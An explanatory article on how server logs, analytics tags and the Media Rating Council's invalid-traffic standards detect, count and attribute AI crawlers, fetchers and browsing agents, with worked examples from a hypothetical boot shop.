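# Invalid-traffic filtering in web analytics as a way to detect, count and attribute AI agents

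## How websites count visits and what kinds of AI visitor they receive

Web analytics records and counts what happens on a website so that its owner can tell how many people came, where they came from and what they did. These counts have always included some visits by automated programs. Search engines run software that reads pages in bulk, monitoring services check every few minutes that a site is still online, and fraudsters run scripts that click on advertisements. AI systems now visit sites too. Some collect text for training a model, some look up a page to answer a person's question to a chatbot, and some operate a browser and fill in forms on a person's behalf. Analysts built their filters for automated visits to catch the older programs. How well those filters can find AI agents, count them and identify whose they are matters to site owners and to anyone who wants to know how much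 web traffic still comes from people.

Web analytics began with server logs, in which a web server writes a line of text for each request it handles. O'Reilly's *A Quick History of Analytics* describes these logs as originally a diagnostic aid for technical staff. Once publishers and shops began using the logs to measure their audience, automated requests became errors in the count. A publisher sells advertising by the number of people likely to see it, and a shop divides sales by visits to judge whether a page works. A program that reads ten thousand pages overnight inflates the publisher's audience figure and lowers the shop's sales per visit. In the mid-1990s, log files gained a field for the user-agent string, the text a browser or bot sends to identify itself, and analysts could then exclude visitors that identified themselves as bots. Advertising standards later called unwanted visits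 invalid traffic and divided them into general invalid traffic, which routine checks find, and sophisticated invalid traffic, which takes deeper analysis to detect.

An AI agent that buys a train ticket for somebody has a customer behind it, so a site owner may now want to count its visit. The filters were designed to discard such visits, on the assumption that no automated visitor had a customer behind it.

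### One page view in three places

When someone opens the page for a pair of walking boots in an online shop, their browser sends a request, a message asking for a single file, and the server returns the page's text and layout. The browser then requests the pictures and scripts the page needs. According to O'Reilly's *Deconstruct Web Server Logfiles*, the server's log has a line for every image and script as well as for the page, and a typical line holds the visitor's network address, the file, its size, the time and the page that linked to it. One page view, meaning one page loaded once by one visitor, can easily leave dozens of lines.

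The larger units, sessions and visitors, are estimates based on these. A session is a run of requests or events that an analytics tool treats as one visit; many tools end it after half an hour of inactivity. A visitor is whatever the tool counts as the same party across sessions, usually because the browser returns a cookie, a small identifier that the site stored there earlier. A person with a phone and a laptop normally counts as two visitors, and a family sharing one computer may count as one.

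The shop's own server may never receive the request. Large sites commonly put a content-delivery network (CDN) in front of their servers. This is a set of machines, run by a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, that keeps copies of pages close to readers. If the CDN holds a copy of the boot page, it answers the request itself, and the shop's log doesn't record it. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a study of how AI search services retrieve pages, turned caching off on their test site behind Cloudflare so that every request would reach their log. A server log from behind a CDN will also tend to overstate AI crawlers' share of requests. Chen and colleagues cite a report from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, that AI crawlers favour rarely read pages. Wikimedia's regional caches hold no copies of those pages, so the requests go to its central data centres. People mostly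 read popular pages, which the caches do hold.

The CDN's log covers the requests that the cache answered as well as those it passed on to the website's server. Microsoft's analytics product Clarity uses logs from Fastly, Amazon CloudFront and Cloudflare for its AI bot report, which breaks requests down by operator, purpose and page. The report covers only "verified" bots, so it leaves out any agent that does not identify itself.

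The last place to count visits is the browser. Most analytics tools use a tag, a short piece of JavaScript code in the page, which the browser runs to report back to the analytics company. COUNTER is a standard that libraries and publishers use to report the use of online journals. According to its *Page Tagging*, the count goes up when the page opens in a browser, whether or not the server received a request, so a page loaded from a cache still counts. The analyst Avinash Kaushik also stressed this advantage in *The Great Web Data Capture Debate*, which compared tags with logs for companies choosing between them. According to COUNTER, tags can also report events that involve no request to the web server, such as scrolling.

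A tag cannot record a visitor that runs no JavaScript. In the autumn of 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether the retrieval services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI run it. They built pages containing secret codes, some in plain text and some scrambled inside a script so that only software that ran the script could read them, and then asked each service for the codes. All three returned the plain codes but none of the scrambled ones, and none requested the separate script file that one version of the page called for. If a person asks ChatGPT about the boots and ChatGPT looks up the page, the visit appears in the log but not in the tag's data.

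Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, found that programming tools leave similarly little activity for a website to record. Borysenko told nine coding agents and six chat assistants to fetch a documentation page, using an identical instruction three times each, and logged the requests. Nine of the fifteen sent a single request, four sent two, one sent three and one sent four. None produced the clicks, scrolls, searches and sign-ups that a documentation site would normally record. Borysenko expects this to appear in analytics reports as a sharply higher bounce rate, the share of visits that end after one page. That holds for reports built on logs, but reports built on tags don't count a visit from a visitor that runs no scripts, so their bounce rate is unaffected.

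Two of the coding agents Borysenko tested, Aider and OpenCode, fetched the page with a headless browser, which runs scripts without opening a window, so an analytics tag could have recorded their visits. Adobe warns its analytics customers that some newer AI agents execute only part of a page's JavaScript, so the data includes only some of their interactions.

Comparing the server log with the analytics tag gives a crude test for automation. xAI's fetcher sends the user-agent string of an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser on a Mac, so it looks like a person's browser. A real browser would also request the page's scripts and normally trigger the tag. The test is weaker if it relies only on whether the tag fired, because many people block analytics scripts. It fails completely against an AI system that operates a full browser.

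### Four kinds of AI visitor

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studies whether websites can recognise AI systems that browse, and sorts AI bots into four kinds. The names in the table are those the companies publish for their own software.

| Kind | What starts a visit | Examples | Trace in a server or CDN log | Trace in a tag's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | The company's own collecting of text for models | GPTBot, ClaudeBot | Requests for many pages | Usually none |
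| Search crawler | The company's own indexing | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | Requests for many pages | Usually none |
| User-triggered fetcher | A person's question to an assistant | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | Often a single request | Usually none |
| Browsing agent | A task that a person hands over | Google-Agent, ChatGPT's cloud browser | The page with its images and scripts | Page views, clicks and typing |

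Some AI crawlers run JavaScript. According to Vercel's *The rise of the AI crawler*, as of December 2024 Apple's crawler did, as did the Googlebot infrastructure that Gemini relied on, while the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance and Perplexity did not. There is stronger evidence that browsing agents run JavaScript. Wang and colleagues built a test website with its own recording script and had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum there, with about a thousand runs for each agent. The script collected browser details and interaction events from all seven.

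Training and search crawlers differ in purpose, but a log records only their requests. OpenAI lets site owners allow or refuse GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot separately, but says that if a site allows both, it may use a single crawl for training and search. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paying sites when AI systems use them, points out that Google's main crawler likewise serves both its search engine and its AI products. A site that counts training crawlers by name may therefore undercount the requests that supply data to a model.

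Some companies also group fetchers with browsing agents. Google defines a fetcher as a program that typically makes a single request on behalf of a user, yet since March 2026 its list of user-triggered fetchers has included Google-Agent, its name for agents on its own machines that navigate the web and perform actions. In September 2026, the CDN company Akamai announced that it was splitting its AI category into training crawlers, search crawlers, and "AI fetchers and agents" (Lyons, 2026, *Introducing More Granular Controls for AI Bot Traffic*). Grouping fetchers with agents is sensible for deciding which visitors to let in, since both act for a person, but it is awkward for measurement. A tag almost never records fetchers but records browsing agents in full, so their combined total cannot be compared with anything in a tag-based report. Anthropic keeps them apart, using Claude-User for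 fetches and Claude-Agent for the browsers it hosts.

### Whose browser the agent uses

A browsing agent can run on the AI company's machines or on the user's own. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a virtual computer, which keeps it separate from the user's open tabs, cookies and passwords and lets it continue working after the user shuts their laptop (MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*). A site can recognise it with some confidence because OpenAI cryptographically signs each request and publishes the key for checking the signature, under a scheme named Web Bot Auth (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*).

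Claude in Chrome, by contrast, is an extension that lets Claude act in the user's own browser, on the page already open and with the accounts already signed in, according to Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how ChatGPT can do the same in a person's regular Chrome. Wang and colleagues note that agents running locally often send generic user-agent strings from home internet connections, and that in those cases neither the string nor the connection distinguishes them from people.

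In a middle arrangement, the agent uses a browser that is built into a desktop app and keeps its state separate from the person's own browser. Anthropic added one to its desktop app in August 2026. It starts without the person's tabs, passwords or logins, though the person can import login cookies site by site (eWeek, *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI's desktop app also has a built-in browser with separate state. These products change quickly. ChatGPT Atlas, a whole browser built around an agent and one of the seven that Wang and colleagues tested, was due to close on 9 August 2026, less than a year after its launch (Stan, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026).

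The visitor count depends on which browser an agent uses. An agent in the person's own Chrome sends back the cookie that the boot shop set last week, so the tool adds the agent's clicks to that person's history and the number of visitors stays the same. An agent in a cloud browser doesn't have that cookie on its first visit, so the tool counts the same customer again as a new visitor.

### People whom a chatbot sends

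Chatbots also send human visitors to websites. If ChatGPT's answer about boots includes a link and the person clicks it, an ordinary browser opens the page, the tag runs, and the referrer field (which gives the site the visitor came from) may read chatgpt.com. Borysenko lists chatgpt.com, perplexity.ai, claude.ai, gemini.google.com and others as sources to watch, and suggests they may give some visibility into agent-driven traffic. That view is indirect at best, because these referrals count people who clicked and exclude the page fetches behind the chatbot's answers.

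One question to an AI assistant can produce a fetch, recorded in the server log, and then, a minute later, a human page view, recorded by both the log and the tag. More often it produces only the fetch. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Cloudflare publishes the number of pages a company's crawlers request for each visit the company refers. For Anthropic, this ratio was roughly 70,900 in one week of June 2025, and *terms.txt* reports that it fell from about 4,600 in late June 2026 to below 2,000 in July, as Anthropic split its traffic among agents with separate purposes. The ratio is a poor guide to how many agents there are, because it can more than halve in weeks while a company relabels its software.

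### Detection, estimation and attribution

Suppose the boot shop's data contain a session in which a visitor opened a product page, chose a size, put the boots in the basket and left at the payment step. The owner can ask whether the visitor was software (detection), how many of the month's sessions came from software (estimation), or whose agent made the visit (attribution).

A method may do well on one of these and badly on the others. If the session had carried a valid signature from ChatGPT's cloud browser, the owner would know that it was automated and which company's product sent it. The owner still wouldn't know the month's total, because some of the thousands of unsigned sessions may come from agents in people's own browsers. An odd pattern of clicks might show that a session was automated without showing who made the agent. An estimate of the total can be about right even if many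 individual verdicts are wrong, provided that somebody has measured how often the filter errs in each direction.

An estimate also has to specify whether it counts requests, questions or people, because these totals can differ widely and a server log contains only requests. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's service sent a median of one request per question, then used its stored copy to answer further questions for about half an hour, including questions from other customers. A hundred people asking about the boots within that half hour could leave one line in the log. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, many of them at the same moment, so a hundred questions about a hundred fresh pages would leave about six hundred lines.

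"Whose agent" also needs defining. A crawler works for the company that runs it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* argues that an agent booking a flight acts for the end user, and it may do so through a remote browser rented from another company, such as Browserbase. Identifying the boot shop's Tuesday visitor could therefore mean identifying the product, the model inside it, the company operating the browser or the customer who wanted boots, and evidence that identifies one of these may not identify the other three.

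## What the invalid-traffic standards require

The boot shop's owner can decide privately whether an agent's visit counts, but once advertising money depends on the count, an industry standard usually applies. The main one is the *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) from the Media Rating Council (MRC), a US industry body that sets rules for measuring audiences and accredits measurement companies that pass an audit. The addendum updated the MRC's first guidelines on invalid traffic, issued in October 2015, and interim updates followed in April 2024. As of July 2026, the MRC was still auditing against these documents and had not decided how to treat an agent that shops for a person.

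Under the 2020 standard, traffic is invalid if its records are too poor or incomplete to use, or if for any other reason it is not "legitimate traffic that should be included in measurement counts". Invalid traffic can come from automation, but also from people who are paid to click on advertisements and from sites that hide one advertisement behind another. A count of invalid traffic is therefore not a count of bots, let alone of AI agents.

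Only companies that submit to an audit must follow the rules, though the MRC encourages others to do so. The rules cover audience and page counts as well as advertising, with exceptions for categories that make no sense where there are no ads.

### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

Lists and standard checks are enough to find general invalid traffic (GIVT), but finding sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) may require evidence from several sources or extensive human investigation. The table lists the MRC's example categories for each.

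| What is wrong | GIVT | SIVT |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor is automated | Bots, spiders and crawlers; user-agent strings from no known browser | Automation tools, emulators and testing systems; infected or hijacked devices; bots posing as legitimate users |
| The connection is suspect | Data centres known to send invalid traffic | Proxies that manipulate traffic counts |
| The activity is suspect | Activity that breaks set limits, such as on speed or repetition | Forced or accidental clicks; people or programs with an incentive to generate activity |
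| Nobody could see the ad | Pages loaded in advance and never opened; ads of 0×0 or 1×1 pixels; devices unable to display images | Hidden or stacked ads; hijacked ad tags; adware |
| The records are false | None listed | Faked views, clicks or locations; misrepresented sites and apps; planted cookies; pirated content used to falsify traffic |
| Good and bad traffic share a source | None listed | Separating the two when they are closely mixed |

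The MRC may reclassify traffic from SIVT to GIVT when an industry list starts to include traffic that once took an investigation to find. An AI agent's traffic could be reclassified in the same way if the agent's maker published the network addresses it uses, even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

Every accredited company must filter GIVT. It has to apply lists of bots and data centres, and at a minimum it must filter the addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that consistently send invalid traffic. It must look at any visitor that requests robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may read. It must also check how fast a visitor's events follow one another, whether they repeat or come at regular intervals, and whether the browser's stated details contradict each other. Companies may block traffic before an ad appears, but they must also check afterwards, partly because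 a fraudster can learn from a block which trick has failed.

The MRC strongly encourages SIVT filtering for basic ad counts and requires it when a company reports audiences by demographic group or credits sales to particular ads. It does not describe detection methods in detail because that would help people evade detection. It encourages traps that catch only software, properly tested CAPTCHAs and, where privacy rules allow, fingerprinting. To be accredited for SIVT detection, a company must cover every category that applies to what it measures.

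### What an audit checks

Much of an audit concerns how the company runs its filters. The MRC expects written procedures, evidence justifying each filter, and at least one risk assessment a year that considers websites, mobile apps and internet television separately. Someone independent of the sales team must be responsible for data quality. The company must also vet its business partners, because a fraudster could sign up as a customer to learn which fake visits get through.

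Auditors check GIVT filtering when they accredit a particular metric. For example, Google's advertising help pages mark *General Invalid Traffic (GIVT) Clicks* as accredited by the MRC. SIVT detection can receive its own accreditation.

Accreditation doesn't show what share of AI agents a filter catches. Companies analyse false positives internally, along with any missed cases they know of, but the standard sets no minimum detection rate for any kind of visitor. It generally treats an error as material if it reaches 5% of reported activity, alone or combined with other errors. If agents produced 2% of a campaign's impressions, a filter could miss all of those impressions and that error alone would still be below the threshold. The MRC allows a lower threshold for very large campaigns.

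Evidence for detecting invalid traffic is becoming scarcer because privacy rules and browser changes can hide a visitor's network address or shorten its user-agent string. This weakens both lists and activity checks. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) therefore requires companies to assess at least once a year how far their detection relies on these signals. It also requires companies that detect SIVT to report the percentage of invalid activity on each website or app, above a minimum volume. A publisher popular with AI agents may look bad in such a report even if it has done nothing to attract them.

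### One campaign through the filters

Suppose the boot shop advertises on a hiking magazine's website, and its ads produce 100,000 impressions. An impression is one ad that has loaded and begun to display. The measurement company lacks the information to judge 8,000 of them, perhaps because its script was blocked. Of the other 92,000, it classifies 7,000 as GIVT and 3,000 as SIVT.

| Reporting stage | Taken out | Impressions left |
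|---|---|---|
| Gross: completely unfiltered | 0 | 100,000 |
| Enough information to decide | 8,000 unknown | 92,000 |
| Net: after GIVT filtering | 7,000 | 85,000 |
| Total Net: after SIVT filtering | 3,000 | 82,000 |

The MRC defines a company's decision rate as the share of traffic it can judge valid or invalid, which here is 92%. The unknown 8,000 count as neither, so the invalid rate is 10,000 out of 92,000, or about 10.9%. Under the 2024 updates, the company must also separate impressions that it cannot judge because of privacy restrictions. If it has evidence that a visitor was trying to evade detection, it should count the traffic as invalid rather than unknown.

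Suppose that browsing agents produced 1,200 of the original impressions. The filters catch 500 as GIVT because those agents declare themselves, and another 50 as SIVT. Another 100 are among the unknowns, and the remaining 550 stay in the Total Net figure. The filters flag about 46% of the agents' impressions, but the shop cannot work that out from its report, because the 7,000 cases of GIVT also include impressions from search crawlers, monitoring tools and everything else on the list.

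A company may publish a more detailed breakdown of invalid traffic, but the MRC has generally not considered one for accreditation, because the categories overlap and different companies would classify the same visit differently. It makes an exception for crawlers that a publisher allows on its site for purposes such as measurement. SIVT totals normally cover a whole campaign, so that nobody can use them to test individual evasion techniques. These precautions against fraud are sensible, but they give outsiders very little data for estimating the number of agents.

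The shop also cannot call the final 82,000 impressions "human". The MRC forbids that label because even SIVT filtering misses some automation and does not verify that a person was present. The 100,000 impressions also leave out some AI visits. A user-triggered fetcher that reads the magazine's text without displaying the ads produces no impression, so its visit is not counted as valid or invalid.

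### Where a browsing agent falls

ChatGPT's cloud browser is easy to identify because it signs its requests, so if its traffic is invalid, it belongs under GIVT. But the data-centre category excludes legitimate browsing from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a remote server. That exception clearly covers an office worker whose desktop runs in a data centre. Whether it also covers software that browses on a customer's behalf is an open question, and the 2020 text predates products like ChatGPT's cloud browser.

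An agent running in the customer's own Chrome is harder to classify. The MRC has a category for automated browsing on devices that also have other uses, but its examples are infected or hijacked machines and automation run for an incentive, whereas a customer with Claude in Chrome chose to install it. The category for bots posing as legitimate users is a closer fit, since such an agent often sends an ordinary browser's user-agent string. But the browser does belong to the customer, so it is debatable whether the agent is posing.

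The rule about closely mixed traffic may prove the most relevant to AI agents. The MRC wrote it for compromised machines, where a company must remove the malware's activity while trying to keep the owner's. A person who compares boots for ten minutes and then tells an agent to finish the order creates much the same technical problem. Discarding the whole session would lose a real visitor, while keeping it would attribute the agent's page views to the person.

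Google's definitions of known crawlers and automated browsing also leave out undeclared agents that work on a person's instructions. Google's *Filtering invalid traffic to ensure quality* defines a known crawler as one that declares itself non-human. "Automated browsing", a form of SIVT, covers undeclared programs that act without user involvement, and refers mainly to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Google might still remove an undeclared agent's clicks under another heading, such as irregular patterns, which include duplicate clicks.

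The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement*, dated 8 July 2026, lists several grey areas. One is "agentic validity", meaning how to distinguish ad exposure through an agent with a human involved. The MRC also expects declared AI crawlers to complicate GIVT and more undeclared ones to appear. As of that date, it had not ruled on whether a shopping agent is valid. New AI standards are due in phases through 2026 and early 2027.

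### How verification companies classify agents

Advertisers rarely apply the standard themselves. They hire verification companies, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, to check where their ads appeared and whether the audience was valid. These companies have had to classify agents without waiting for the MRC.

In November, DoubleVerify (2025) announced a product for measuring AI agents that placed three groups under invalid-traffic analytics: declared AI bots, evasive scrapers that alter their credentials, and automated or agentic browsing, including sessions in ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser. A month later, DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot* (2025) gave a simpler rule that classifies declared AI activity as GIVT and undeclared or evasive activity as SIVT. Under that rule, an agent that sends an ordinary Chrome user-agent string would presumably be SIVT, even if it was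 not meant to evade detection.

Integral Ad Science told the trade publication Digiday that it reports declared AI agents as general invalid traffic (GIVT) and does not regard them as fraud, "so advertisers do not pay for non-human traffic". According to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, neither Integral Ad Science nor DoubleVerify was then separating agents from the rest of GIVT, though DoubleVerify's new product was meant to do so.

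The two companies also draw a moral distinction between the categories. Integral Ad Science describes GIVT as legitimate bots, and *IAS’s Multi-Tiered Approach to Combatting Ad Fraud* equates SIVT with malicious bots designed to go undetected. DoubleVerify's *AI Crawlers and Scrapers Are Contributing to an Increase* likewise contrasts GIVT with "inherently malicious" SIVT. The MRC instead separates the categories by how hard the traffic is to detect, and some of its SIVT examples, such as testing systems and accidental clicks, need not involve malice. A harmless agent that is hard to recognise is SIVT by the MRC's test but fits neither of Integral Ad Science's descriptions. A rise in SIVT could therefore come from harmless agents, such as people's shopping assistants, rather than from fraud.

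Firms have also disputed which bots count as declared. In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that advertisers had paid for ads shown to declared bots, and that a publisher tool from Integral Ad Science had labelled such bots as valid, human traffic 17% of the time. Integral Ad Science called the claims unsubstantiated and misleading. DoubleVerify said that most of the report's examples came from URLScan, a bot that does not declare itself and is not on the industry's list of known bots. Since the firms disagreed about how to classify a long-established bot, there is little reason to expect uniform treatment of year-old AI agent products.

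### Whether an agent's visit is "invalid"

The case for excluding agents is that advertisers are paying for human attention. Bjorke (2025), in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, writes for Google that invalid traffic is ad activity that does not come from "a real person with genuine interest". Barrett Media's *If AI Is Part of the Audience, How Should It Be Counted?* quotes a summary of the current system: "If a human didn't see it, it doesn't count."

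DoubleVerify has argued for including some AI agents. Its head of fraud research, Gilit Saporta, gave an example in MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*. Saporta asks the Comet browser for a peach-scented hair product and gives it permission to shop. In such cases, the agent sometimes sees ads while shopping. The customer is real and interested in the product, and the agent may partly decide what to buy. MediaPost reported that DoubleVerify's new service would exclude invalid agents and include those that act for consumers an advertiser wants to reach. DoubleVerify has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the service.

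An agent that makes a real purchase may still generate clicks that aren't worth paying for. When a DoubleVerify researcher had Comet shop for body lotion, the browser generated dozens of clicks and searches. Saporta also noted that agents sometimes click in the wrong place or get stuck at the checkout, which inflates the counts. If the boot shop pays 50p a click and an agent clicks the same ad twelve times, the shop has spent £6 to reach one customer. The case for paying to reach agents depends on whether ads influence what they choose, and DoubleVerify did not report whether any ad had influenced Comet's choice.

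Discarding the agent's traffic can also make an ad look less effective than it is. The MRC bars companies from crediting an ad for a sale that followed invalid traffic. If the agent clicks the ad and buys the boots, the shop gets paid, but its campaign report shows no sale. With enough such orders, the owner might cancel an ad that was working.

Invalid traffic can lead a publisher to lose an advertiser entirely, not only payment for a few impressions. Digiday reported that a mid-sized buyer stopped all its advertising on the news site Salon after Integral Ad Science warned of invalid traffic there. Justin Wohl, who works for Salon, blamed a spike in AI agents and complained that many of the site's readers were still human. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, had looked for the same problem and found too little of this traffic to worry about. Salon's experience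 may be unusual, but it shows that a buyer may pull its advertising over an invalid-traffic figure that combines assistants fetching articles with fraud. The MRC's July 2026 list of grey areas includes this kind of "publisher collateral damage" from AI scraping.

Much of the argument would no longer matter if reports listed agents' impressions separately. Buyers and sellers could then agree on a price for them, even zero, without first agreeing on whether they are valid.

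### COUNTER's separate category

Libraries and scholarly publishers have chosen a separate line for AI usage in their COUNTER reports. The figures matter to both because a library may cancel a subscription that looks little used. COUNTER's Code of Practice previously barred publishers from counting AI usage, according to the *COUNTER Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Usage Tracking* (2026) from NISO, a US standards organisation for libraries and publishers.

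By 2025 that exclusion was hard to sustain. COUNTER's *Generative and Agentic AI* (2025) explained that the rules on bots dated from before ordinary readers could easily launch their own agents. Its working group now saw a much less clear distinction between people, agents that people had started, and traditional crawlers. Silverchair's *Working Without a Rubric*, by a member of that group, describes libraries' human usage falling while publishers' raw usage spiked. According to a text on Library Learning Space, libraries that had licensed AI tools seemed to see larger falls than those that still sent readers directly to the content. This is consistent with readers switching to AI, but it does not prove that the tools caused the fall.

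COUNTER had promised not to make changes that would break existing reports before 2030, so it wrote an optional extension. It published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of February. COUNTER (2026) reports that 97.5% of respondents supported adding an "Agent" category alongside the existing ones for regular use and text mining. A strong majority also wanted AI activity measured separately so that it would not distort the human figures. Respondents asked for a very precise definition of an agent.

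COUNTER's final guidance, *Generative and Agentic AI usage metrics* (2026), came out on 20 April. Publishers must still exclude malicious bots, but should include AI systems as the guidance describes. AI usage appears only when a library asks for it, and never in the standard versions of the reports. The guidance defines "Agent" more broadly than respondents had wanted, covering content accessed by any AI system, whether a summary button on the publisher's own site or a program that plans and carries out a long search.

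The new measures count what goes into an answer. Suppose a researcher asks a publisher's AI tool about a disease, and the tool builds its reply from seven passages of one article. The publisher records one generated response. Because the tool had access to the full text, the publisher also records seven total requests and one unique request for the article. It records the same numbers of "investigations", a broader measure that includes use of information about an article. Passages that the tool examined but did not use do not count. The Scholarly Kitchen's *There's an Elephant in the Room but Not in Your Usage Reports* (2026) uses the term "AI reads" for the automated usage generated when an AI expands one question into several searches. By leaving out unused passages, COUNTER keeps a single question from dominating the report but understates how much the AI retrieved.

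A publisher can apply these rules to a tool on its own platform because it can see which passages the tool used. When ChatGPT requests an article, the publisher can see only that something fetched it. COUNTER says outside services should report such usage to publishers, but it exempts AI reporting from its formal audits and designed the guidance mainly for publishers' own tools. It planned a second phase of work for spring and summer 2026. In June, NISO's *Workshops Highlight Standards Needed for Tracking Provenance, Attribution, and Usage* (2026) still described challenges in tracking use by readers who get their answers without visiting the publisher's site.

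The separate category also depends on the publisher recognising the agent, and the guidance gives no method for this. If a student logs in through the university library and asks a browsing agent to read twenty articles, a publisher that does not detect the agent will report all twenty as regular use.

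## Filtering by declared identity

The easiest way to detect an automated visitor is to check the name it gives in its user-agent string. Software can compare the string with a list of known bots in a fraction of a second, even a year later from a saved log. This detects only visitors that identify themselves, and some of the names are false because anyone can change the string. Companies have therefore added checks that tie a name to a network address or a cryptographic key.

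### The IAB list

The advertising industry shares one list for this purpose, the International Spiders and Bots List ("spider" is an older word for a crawler). The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade body, created it in January 2006 by merging its own list with one from ABC UK, which audits media audiences. The list is also known by the name of IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's technical arm. According to IAB UK's *International IAB/ABC Spiders and Bots list*, ABC UK has had to adjust claimed traffic by up to 60% because of robots.

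The list consists of two text files. One holds pieces of text that appear in the user-agent strings of real browsers, and the other holds pieces that identify known robots. In guidance for companies that use the files, the IAB (2019) gives the order in which to apply them:

1. Compare the visitor's string with the valid-browser file. If no entry matches, the visitor is a bot.
2. If an entry matches, compare the string with the robots file. If no entry matches there, the visitor is not a bot.
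3. If a robot entry matches, check the exceptions attached to that entry. The visitor is a bot unless its string contains one of them.

The MRC requires all three steps as part of filtering general invalid traffic (GIVT).

Each entry is a line of fields separated by vertical bars. The IAB's sample for the valid-browser file is `Mozilla/|1|1`. The first 1 makes the entry active, and the second means that "Mozilla/" must come at the start of the string, as it does in nearly every browser's. The sample for the robots file is `googlebot|1||0|2|0`, which matches "googlebot" anywhere in the string, regardless of case. The empty field is for exceptions, and the 2 means that the bot affects both page and ad counts.

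In another sample entry, `obot|1|robotics|0|0|0`, the fragment "obot" catches any string containing "robot". The exception "robotics" lets through browsers that carried the brand of US Robotics, a modem maker, which the fragment would otherwise catch.

Some companies skip the valid-browser file and remove only known robots, which ABC UK calls the single-pass method. For example, a script might send "python-requests/2.31", the default string of a popular programming library. The single-pass method counts the script as a person until someone adds it to the robots file, while the two-file method classifies it as a bot even if nobody has reported it, because no real browser sends that string.

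### Four visits to the boot shop

Suppose the boot shop's log contains these four lines, with the strings shortened:

```
192.0.2.10     09:14  /boots  Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh...) Chrome/131.0.0.0 Safari/537.36; compatible; OAI-SearchBot/1.3
192.0.2.77     09:20  /boots  Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36...; compatible; ChatGPT-User/1.0
198.51.100.23  09:31  /boots  Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh...) Chrome/138.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
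203.0.113.5    09:40  /boots  Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh...) Chrome/131.0.0.0 Safari/537.36; compatible; OAI-SearchBot/1.3
```

OpenAI's search crawler made the 09:14 request, and its fetcher made the 09:20 request because somebody had asked ChatGPT about boots. The 09:31 visitor was a browsing agent. The 09:40 visitor was a scraper on a rented server, whose owner had copied the search crawler's user-agent string, hoping the shop lets search engines in. Suppose also that the robots file has entries for `oai-searchbot` and `chatgpt-user`.

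| Visitor | Valid-browser file | Robots file | Verdict | Name the shop would record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Match | Match | Bot | OpenAI's search crawler (right) |
| Fetcher | Match | Match | Bot | OpenAI's fetcher (right) |
| Browsing agent | Match | No match | Not a bot (wrong) | None |
| Impostor | Match | Match | Bot | OpenAI's search crawler (wrong) |

The valid-browser file made no difference because all four strings begin with "Mozilla/". The search crawler's string, which OpenAI publishes, is an ordinary Chrome string with a name added to the end. The result therefore depended on the robots file. If no entry in that file had matched the fetcher's string, the filter would have counted the fetcher as a person.

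Adding an entry to the filter's list would not fix its misclassification of the browsing agent. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browsing agent at the time, to open a page on his own site, and logged the request. Willison (2025) reports in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* that the agent sent the same user-agent string as the latest version of Chrome on a Mac. An entry matching that string would also remove every customer using that browser.

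A filter can detect a bot correctly and still attribute it to the wrong operator. Here it correctly excludes the impostor scraper from the human audience, which is enough for an advertiser. But a shop that wanted to know how often OpenAI indexes its pages would count two visits when there was only one.

### How entries get onto the list

The Alliance for Audited Media, a US auditing body, vets proposed changes to the list, and a policy board approves them. According to ABC UK, the board includes representatives of Adobe, Google, Yahoo and Hearst. Subscribers receive a new version by the 25th of each month, with emergency updates only for critical changes. An agent that launches on the 26th may therefore stay off the list for a month even if someone reports it that day, and for longer if no one reports it.

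These delays can produce false trends. Suppose Google-Agent makes 300 visits a month to the boot shop, running the analytics tag each time, and an entry for it takes effect in June. The shop's reported audience falls by 300 visits that month, even though the same people are still sending the same agents.

The IAB advises companies to test each new version of the file before using it, by comparing it with the old one, running it on a sample of recent user-agent strings, and checking how many records it would remove under each string. A site owner with access to a server log can use the same procedure to count declared agents by name. This count will include impostors and omit any pages that a CDN served from its cache.

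Some bots have no distinctive user-agent string to list. ABC UK keeps a separate list of network addresses that, according to IAB Europe, typically belong to site-monitoring tools and to robots with generic strings. This list could in principle include an agent that runs on a company's servers, but not one that runs in a customer's browser, because that agent uses the address of the customer's home connection.

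### What analytics users can see

Google Analytics automatically excludes traffic from known bots, which it identifies using the IAB list and Google's own research. According to Google's *Known bot-traffic exclusion*, users can't turn this filter off or see how much traffic it has removed. The help page doesn't list the bots, so the boot shop can't tell whether visits from Google-Agent are missing from its reports.

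This makes it hard to tell why an agent is missing from the reports. ChatGPT-User normally doesn't appear in Google Analytics, but the filter is probably not the reason, since the fetcher runs no JavaScript and never triggers the tag. Google-Agent does operate a browser, and it declares itself with a user-agent string that the trade site PPC Land quotes as containing "compatible; Google-Agent". If the shop finds no trace of it, either the filter removed its visits or there weren't any. A browsing agent with a plain Chrome string will probably be counted as a person, unless Google identifies it some other way through its own research.

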